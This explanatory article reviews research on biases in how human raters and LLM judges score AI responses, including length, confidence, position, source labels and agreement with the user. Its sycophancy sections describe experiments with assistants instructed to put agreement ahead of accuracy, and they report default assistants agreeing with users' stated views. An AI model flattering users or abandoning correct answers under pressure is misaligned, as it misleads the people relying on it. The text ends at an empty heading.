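# Bias in human and LLM ratings of AI responses, and how instructions and personas change it

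## What does a rating of an AI response measure, and when is it biased?

A rating of an AI response is a judgement of how good or acceptable the response is. Human raters, who include crowdworkers and specialists such as clinicians, score or compare responses for a developer or researcher. LLM judges are large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) prompted to do the same. Expert rating is expensive and hard to scale, and older automatic measures mostly counted the words that a response shared with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that such word counts work badly for open-ended writing. LLM judges seemed to offer a way around both problems.

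Developers use ratings in training, ranking and safety testing. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM judges are used in all three.

Training is where a bias in the ratings does most to shape a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a rater will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives two projects of 2022 as examples, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Both used the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

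P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The reward that best fits their choices is then higher for the longer response by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training rewards the language model for length.

Leaderboards rank models by their ratings. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, while MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, originally used GPT-4 as the judge. In safety tests, a rater decides whether a response or a course of action broke a rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks for AI agents share the assumption that the judge's verdict reliably shows whether the agent complied.

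### Three ways to rate one response

For example, a user asks an AI why the Moon always shows the same side to Earth, and the AI responds, "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go round Earth, so we always see the same side."

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses and picks the better one. If the second response is "The Moon does not rotate", the better one here is the first. Gu and colleagues describe versions that allow a tie, and some that separate "both good" from "both bad".

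A pointwise score is a rating of one response on its own, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A rater might give the Moon answer 4 out of 5 because it is correct and clear but leaves out why the two periods match.

With a rubric, the rater checks the response against a list of criteria. For this question, the criteria could be that the response states that the Moon rotates, states that its rotation and orbit take equal time, and explains that tidal forces made those times equal. The answer meets two of the three criteria. If the rubric's writer gives the second criterion double weight, the answer scores three points out of four.

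The rating format partly determines which biases can occur. If a rater adds a point to every response, pointwise scores rise but pairwise choices stay the same. Position bias, which means favouring a response because of its place in the order shown, can occur only when the rater sees at least two responses. A rubric shifts some of the judgement from the rater to the rubric's author. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary LLM judging, where the criteria are typically implicit. But written criteria can also be flawed. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists rubrics that miss important qualities, combine several qualities in one criterion, count one quality twice or reward the opposite of what they should. A rubric can also produce a tie when both responses meet the same criteria.

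### Noise, disagreement and bias

Nobody can observe "quality" directly. Measurement theory, a body of work from the social sciences, deals with this by separating a broad concept (a good answer) from a specific definition of it (an answer that a beginner would understand and that contains no errors), from the instrument (a judge prompt and a 1–5 scale) and from the score that comes out. On this account, as *LLJ Cards* (2026) puts it for LLM judges, a measurement is valid when the scores can be meaningfully read in terms of the specific definition. For a single score, a simple way to write the problem is:

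score = what the response merits under the definition + bias + noise

Noise is variation with no consistent direction. The same LLM judge can return different verdicts on the same pair because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Human raters can waver too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth at least twice. Averaging reduces noise. If single ratings scatter by one point, the mean of 100 independent ratings scatters by a tenth of a point.

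Raters may also disagree because they have different but defensible ideas of what a response should do. A physics teacher may mark the Moon answer down for omitting tides, while a parent may prefer it without them. In mental-health safety testing, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts to their different professional frameworks and norms. Collecting more ratings does not remove this kind of disagreement and only shows which view most of the hired raters hold.

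How often groups of raters disagree depends on how disagreement is counted. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats that figure as a lower bound because unanimous pairs are easier to judge, though with only two raters in each group, some of the unanimity must be chance. Both groups' labels ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order, but Jha estimates that switching groups would move at least one model with probability 0.28 on a six-model leaderboard and 0.86 on a ten-model one. Reward models are more exposed to these disagreements because they learn from individual comparisons, while a leaderboard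 averages over many.

Rating bias is a systematic shift in ratings caused by something the rating is not meant to measure. Unlike noise, it remains after averaging. If every rater adds half a point for bold headings, the mean of a thousand raters is also half a point higher. Leniency is a simple example of bias: a tendency to give high scores or to pass doubtful responses. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) used three human raters, whose mean scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Correlations between their ratings were weak but positive, at about 0.17, but correlation ignores constant differences in generosity. Krippendorff's alpha, which takes those differences into account, was 0.014, indicating almost no agreement.

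Bias in ratings distorts a comparison when it affects some of the compared conditions more than others, though a bias that affects every response equally may do little harm to a ranking. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an LLM judge that flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, although the researchers wanted to count only falsehoods that a system had itself asserted. The judge therefore treated a system's report of a teammate's mistake as the system's own mistake. Such reports were more common under one of the conditions compared, so the error biased the comparison against that condition rather than just adding noise.

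### Comparison with a trusted answer

Researchers can show a bias by comparing ratings with answers they already trust, usually called gold labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, each from a random subset of ten required elements, so that the correct verdict on every element was known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged which elements were present. On the 180 answers with usable output, it was wrong on 4.72% of elements. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Noise of equal strength in both directions would have produced similar error rates, so the difference shows that the judge was lenient, at least on these 13 questions.

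Few real responses have an inherently correct rating, so gold labels are usually human ratings, including any bias in them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets from surface form alone, including 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. A judge that favours the same surface features would therefore score well against these labels. The labels are not necessarily wrong, since longer answers may often be better. In RewardBench, a test set whose makers tried to control for length, the shorter response was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a bias towards brevity would raise a judge's score.

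An LLM judge's agreement score also depends on whose labels it is compared with. Jha found that three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%. Part of this gap arises because matching any one expert is easier than matching the majority, but either figure could be reported as "agreement with experts".

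Some items have more than one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examined 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, and found that forcing raters to choose a single answer distorts which LLM judge is selected. Human raters and LLM judges may find the same ratings reasonable but choose different ones, which a validation study then counts as error. Judges selected using these forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using all the ratings that people found acceptable.

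### The invariance test

The other way to detect bias doesn't require knowing the correct rating. In an invariance test, the researcher changes one feature that should not matter, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the rating changes. If the two Moon answers swap places, the judge should still prefer the same answer. A judge who picks whichever answer comes first is biased, regardless of which answer is better. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a testing toolkit, applies this idea to layout, paraphrase and length.

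A single changed verdict may be noise, so the direction of changes also matters. Jha gave one LLM judge the same 500 items twice with the same prompt, temperature and random seed, changing only the required answer format. The verdicts matched on 47.2% of items. Of the verdicts that switched between the two responses, 146 went from A to B and 3 went from B to A, whereas random changes would have split roughly evenly.

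The test's weakness is that someone has to decide which features are irrelevant, and that depends on the criterion. Headings don't make a response more accurate, but they may make it easier to read. Chen and colleagues formalize this point, arguing that whether an edit should leave the verdict unchanged depends on the criterion and can't be determined from the size of the edit or the text alone. Presentation order can safely be treated as irrelevant. Length and tone are arguable, and people who disagree about what makes a good response may also disagree about which features are irrelevant. A failed test also doesn't show which of the two verdicts was better.

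A judge can pass every invariance test and still miss most of the flaws it is meant to catch. For example, a judge that gives every response 4 out of 5 passes them all. Chen and colleagues therefore added the opposite test, a small edit that should change the verdict. For the Moon answer, that might be replacing "once" with "twice". They tested scientific claims that go further than the evidence, such as a finding about one river basin restated as a finding about all basins, and human annotators decided whether each edit really made the claim worse. Across seven LLM judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The researchers had set the cut-off between verdicts to keep stability at 90% or above, and a looser cut-off would make the judges more sensitive but less stable. The result also covers only one kind of flaw.

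### Agreement beyond chance

Studies often sum up a rater by the share of items on which it agrees with another rater. This raw agreement flatters raters who lean the same way. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters chose independently but each used every label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

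Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs. Each prefers response A in 80 of them, and they agree on 80 pairs.

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

By chance, both raters would choose A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of pairs and B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of pairs, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It is this low because the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 pairs in the table where at least one of them chose B. If each rater had chosen A and B equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

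Kappas for LLM judges vary considerably even within one test. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLM judges checked responses to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether the response validated a delusion. Their overall kappas against the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

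In June 2026, Norman and colleagues reported the broadest comparison of raw agreement and kappa, covering 21 LLM judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa against the human labels was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points lower than its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on that benchmark, 0.511, with raw agreement of 84.9%. The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 10 on RewardBench, and about 24 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness.

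Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They estimate chance agreement there at about one third, based on a roughly even split between A, B and tie. With Gemini's raw agreement of 84.9%, that gives a kappa of about 0.77. Gemini's actual kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69. Ties are a more likely explanation for the rest: raw agreement excluded the pairs that humans had called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them, and judges may do badly on those pairs. If so, chance accounts for about 8 points of Gemini's gap and ties for about 26, so the first thing to check about a claim of "85% agreement with humans" is whether it excludes ties.

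Kappa doesn't reveal bias that raters share. If two raters always choose the longer response, and the longer response is A half the time, their kappa is 1.

### Why repeatable ratings can still be biased

A judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdicts every time it is run, so repeating the test under the same conditions won't reveal its bias. Norman and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, when it was used as a judge. Its test–retest reliability was 0.992, but position bias moved its share of verdicts for one side 19 percentage points away from an even split. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more repeatable but doesn't change this kind of bias.

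Statistics that look more sophisticated can fail in the same way. Zhu computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which measures whether the items of a checklist rank responses alike, and got 0.5223 from the LLM judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the error-free ones. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers in the test set differed. In simulations, Zhu moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing that spread while keeping the judge's error rate fixed. To learn about the judge itself, a researcher needs gold labels or has to vary part of the judging process, such as the wording of the judge prompt.

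## Which biases do human raters show?

Human raters tend to prefer longer responses, overlook errors in confident ones and, in some settings, favour responses that agree with the user. Their scores also change when they learn that an AI wrote a text. Some researchers study these biases with forms of the invariance test. Others search existing preference data for features that the preferred responses share. This second method covers far more ratings but can't show that those features caused the preferences.

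### Length

Human raters prefer longer responses more often than shorter ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of this from several preference datasets and cites work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, human judges had almost no position bias and a length bias of +12.9%, compared with +17.3% for LLM judges. But longer responses may also be better, so figures like these don't show how much of the preference is bias.

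In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Practising lawyers chose the higher-level document in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons. But that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers could have been responding to length or to quality.

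The researchers then reversed the lengths by having the model write a new version of the weaker document, keeping the difference in length about the same. For example, if the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had originally preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the pairs, and now preferred it in 43.7%.

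A simple model splits the original preference into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance. The estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, and the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%. The model also assumes that the new documents differed from the old ones only in length. The calculation overstates length bias if the extra words added useful analysis, and understates it if they were padding that made the document worse.

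How much the lengths differed seemed to matter less than which document was longer. In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level document 64.0% of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers' quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

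### Confident tone

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of responses. They gave five language models of the time hidden instructions to respond cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. The models summarized news articles, described products and answered "how to" questions. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, and another marked errors. A third rated how assertive and complex the responses sounded, and these ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

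The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models actually made. To account for this, the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding responses where the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Respond cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
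| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Respond authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' error rates rank the types of response in the reverse order of the researchers'. Authoritative responses had the most errors according to the researchers and the fewest according to the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers found errors in authoritative responses at about one-eleventh of the researchers' rate, and in cautious responses at more than half of it. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident tone may have made checking seem unnecessary.

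The researchers knew what they were testing, and they checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, so each of their rates is based on 15 errors or fewer. Such small counts are still unlikely to explain the large gap for authoritative responses. Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones.

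Raters' overall impression of a response also affected their judgements of specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

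Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but couldn't tell whether confidence raised the scores or better responses sounded more confident. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores is likely to reward confidence. The experiment used language models that are now long out of date, so it doesn't show how well raters find errors in current models' responses.

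### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy bias means favouring a response because it agrees with or flatters the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* claims that human annotators "systematically reward sycophantic responses", citing an earlier analysis in which matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preference. Two other papers from 2026 give a more complicated picture.

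Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had people talk to assistants with different degrees of sycophancy. All four assistants ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and one had no special instructions. The "objective" assistant was told to judge claims on their merits and change its position only if the user gave it a good reason, while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic assistant was told to look for reasons the user might be right and to disagree only gently. The strongly sycophantic one was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

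The instructions worked in benchmark tests. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective assistant's final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the default assistant, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. On a test without such pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to the four assistants. Each person discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective assistant averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the default assistant for satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants to get feedback on emails they had written,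 and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between assistants.

Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the default one on respect, satisfaction or trust, so these ratings don't show that people want as much flattery as possible. One explanation is that the default assistant was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, and its ratings were near the top of the scale. Another is that people rate an assistant lower for challenging them but not much higher for agreeing more.

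People may have disliked the objective assistant's cold manner rather than its disagreement, because its instructions changed both how it spoke and how often it disagreed. The researchers also measured accuracy on different tasks from the ones people rated, so participants were not knowingly choosing false answers over true ones.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sycophancy bias in comparisons that people had already made. They distinguished agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong. An LLM grader labelled each user claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, then rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 checked examples, the grader matched the majority label of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

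The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Community Alignment is a dataset made for studying differences in values, with raters in five countries.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters in three datasets preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one. The difference, as a share of all pairs, was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many pairs, both responses were equally agreeable. Without those ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

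The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and in Community Alignment it slightly reversed. These results suggest that human feedback doesn't always reward flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims, where agreement is most misleading. Arena voters are real users choosing the response they personally like, which may explain part of the difference. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, however, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the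 rater's role.

More agreeable responses may also be warmer or better written, so the gaps may partly reflect those qualities rather than agreement itself. Even a justified preference for agreement can mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly favour responses that agree with them, and the reward model may learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

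### Source labels

Readers may also rate a text differently if they know that an AI wrote it. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (Marco, Rello and Gonzalo, 2024) tested this with film synopses. People wrote half of them, and BART-large, a small language model that the researchers trained for the task, wrote the rest. Sixty-eight business students each scored 60 synopses from 0 to 4 on six qualities, including readability, attractiveness and creativity.

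The researchers ran three versions of the test with the same synopses. In one, the students knew that the set mixed human and AI writing but not which was which, and the AI synopses averaged 2.11 and the human ones 1.85. In another, the students saw the true author of each synopsis, and the averages were 1.98 and 1.88. Revealing the authors cut the AI's lead from 0.26 points to 0.11, mostly because the AI's scores fell by 6%.

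In the remaining version, the researchers falsely told the students that an AI had written everything. Readability scores fell for both kinds of synopsis, but attractiveness scores rose by 16% for the AI synopses and 26% for the human ones, and creativity scores rose by just over 20% for both. Some students said they were surprised by how good the AI's writing was. So the AI label lowered scores when students could compare the AI with human authors, but raised some scores when they thought there were no human authors.

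Different students took part in each version, so some of these differences may come from the students rather than the labels. BART-large is far weaker than current models, and readers' expectations of AI writing have probably changed since the experiment. AI systems wrote both responses in most comparisons developers use for training, so a penalty for AI authorship would mainly distort comparisons between AI and human work.

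### Answers without a settled opinion

Sometimes a rater may have no existing opinion for bias to distort. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many had no stable view. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

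Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people are also inconsistent when they rate AI responses. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater saw an AI respond to "Hello" with a standard greeting three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

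In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, because the content gave the rater little to have an opinion about. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which are opinions people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The response could seem either balanced or evasive. Because all 44 cases had large changes in score, they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

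Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters add bias in one direction as well as random noise. They studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful users' prompts are, from 0 to 100. They measured each rater's consistency by comparing the spread of scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

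The 18.6% may overstate the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared the majority verdicts of different pools with those of all raters together. Using only the consistent raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the inconsistent raters also flipped it on 11. If the 18.6% counts both sets of flips, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts. Any smaller pool of raters might also produce some of these changes.

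A more serious problem is that the consistency measure counts sensible distinctions between prompts on the same theme as inconsistency. If a theme includes both a request for bomb-making instructions and a question about the history of bombs, a rater who scores the first as very harmful and the second as harmless looks inconsistent. The raters labeled inconsistent may therefore include people who make finer distinctions, and their lower harm scores aren't necessarily mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such raters would improve a reward model.

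Their comparison of differently worded prompts is better evidence that some ratings are unstable. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

### Crowd and expert ratings of empathy

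Researchers often measure crowdworkers' errors against experts' ratings. That makes sense for factual accuracy but is harder to justify for a quality such as empathy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared the two groups on 200 text conversations about personal problems. People wrote the supportive replies, so the results apply to ratings of AI responses only by analogy. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered the same questions about 21 components of the replies, such as whether they validated the other person's emotions.

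Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 components. Kumar and colleagues call this "empathy inflation" and suggest that crowdworkers gave people credit for good intentions. But three of the components describe faults: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the other person's emotions. A higher score on one of those would mean less empathy, so the count of 18 alone can't show whether crowdworkers were being generous or just tended to choose higher numbers.

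The groups also disagreed about individual conversations. Kumar and colleagues measured this with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.33 between the crowd and the experts, and 0.58 between one expert and another. (The paper's discussion gives the crowd figure as 0.20, but the median of the values in its results table is 0.33.) For example, one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others took it as validation, understanding or encouragement to say more.

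It is unclear which group was right. In one set of questions, raters judged how far a reply would make the support-seeker feel understood, validated or cared for, and the support-seekers had rated this themselves. On the six components with such ratings, the crowd agreed with the support-seekers more closely (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Since the questions were about the support-seekers' feelings, their own ratings are a natural standard, and the experts did worse by it. But Kumar and colleagues suggest that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have given generous scores to be kind, in which case they would agree even if the crowd had judged the replies no better than the experts.

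Other questions concerned what the supporter did, such as asking questions and encouraging the person to say more. The support-seeker's feelings can't settle whether the supporter did these things. The experts agreed well with one another on these questions, with a median kappa of 0.69, while the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.43. The case for trusting the experts is stronger for questions of this kind.

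## Which biases do LLM judges show?

LLM judges share some human biases, such as favouring longer and more agreeable responses. They can also favour text they wrote, a bias that is rare in human raters. Invariance tests are easier to run on models than on people, because an LLM judge doesn't remember earlier versions of a response.

Many current tests follow CALM, a 2024 framework that automatically alters responses or judge prompts and measures how often the verdict stays the same. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, argue that this method can't distinguish a biased verdict from a mistaken one, because it doesn't check whether the original verdict was correct.

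Their own benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs for which people have already chosen the better response. For most of its 12 biases, a language model rewrites both responses so that the worse one gains a superficial attraction and the better one loses it. To test length bias, for example, it lengthens the worse response and shortens the better one. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judges the new pairs, and the researchers keep only those where it agrees with the original human choice. Each judge gets a sensitivity score:

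sensitivity = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / verdicts that were correct before it

The table gives this score as a percentage for six of the judges, all released in 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Position | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | Authority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
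| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 12.9 | 21.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 28.2 | 43.6 |

Some verdicts change by chance, so not all of this is bias. Across all 12 tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from correct to wrong, and 291 went from wrong to correct. Its net loss was 93 verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's net loss was about 22 points. These figures may be too low, because the filtering kept altered pairs in which Gemini could still identify the better response, and other judges may have found those pairs easier too.

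### Position bias

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, each in both orders. In 70 pairs the same response wins both times, in 24 the judge picks whichever response comes first, and in 6 it picks whichever comes second. Its consistency is 70%, and its lean towards the first position is 24 − 6 = 18 percentage points. If the 30 inconsistent pairs had split evenly, the judge would have had no lean but the same 70% consistency.

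This judge would get different scores in different studies. Norman and colleagues measure how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. Here the first position wins 70 + 48 = 118 of the 200 verdicts, or 59%, so the judge scores 0.09. JudgeBiasBench shows the better response first and then moves it to second place. If the better response won 60 of the 70 consistent pairs, the judge would start with 60 + 24 = 84 correct verdicts and lose 24 of them after the move, giving a sensitivity of 29%. JudgeBiasBench would also not detect a bias towards the second position, because moving the better response there would only make such a judge more accurate.

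Norman and colleagues found position biases from 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B) among their 21 judges on MT-Bench. They call a bias above 0.10 severe, and only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) exceeded that. Like Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable judgments, with a test–retest reliability of 0.988. Newer models were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.094. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning for several judges, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

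The smaller values are rough. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.057, which would normally require at least 11.4% of pairs to change winner when the order changed. But the study reports that only 7.7% of the model's verdicts changed on the same benchmark. Ties may explain the mismatch, because a judge that sometimes declares a tie picks the first response less than half the time even without position bias. Qwen's bias is better established, because JudgeBiasBench also found a large effect of position on that model.

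Position mattered more when the pairs were harder. When the order of the answers changed, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini went from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench. A judge that can't tell which answer is correct may rely more on order, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench.

### Length bias

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in two responses' lengths and the judge's choice. All 21 judges had correlations below 0.011, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller since 2023, but caution that they used only one judge prompt and one way of measuring length.

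JudgeBiasBench, by contrast, found sensitivities to length of 11% to 31% even among the four strongest judges in the table. The age of the models can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B was in both studies. Its length correlation was 0.0011 in the other study, but changing length in JudgeBiasBench overturned 41.2% of its correct verdicts.

Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench's responses unchanged, while JudgeBiasBench used pairs built so that the worse response was longer. A judge may usually pick the better response in ordinary pairs but make mistakes on those pairs. The studies also used different judge prompts, and a prompt that rewards thoroughness could make length matter more.

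There is also reason to doubt the near-zero correlations. With MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, even a judge unaffected by length would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance, so it would be surprising for all 21 judges to fall below 0.011. Chen and colleagues also found that surface features predict many of MT-Bench's human votes. If length is one of those features, judges that agree with those votes should show some correlation with length. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. One possible explanation is that the analysis reversed the lengths for the second order but not the verdicts, which would cancel out any correlation. The study is therefore weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

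JudgeBiasBench may err in the other direction, because shortening a good response can remove something useful. Only 291 of the 500 pairs altered for length passed the filter. Some of the others probably failed because Gemini had never agreed with the human choice, but the rewriting may have made the better response worse in some pairs. The filter also depends on another LLM judge, which may have missed such changes or had its own length bias.

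### Sycophancy bias

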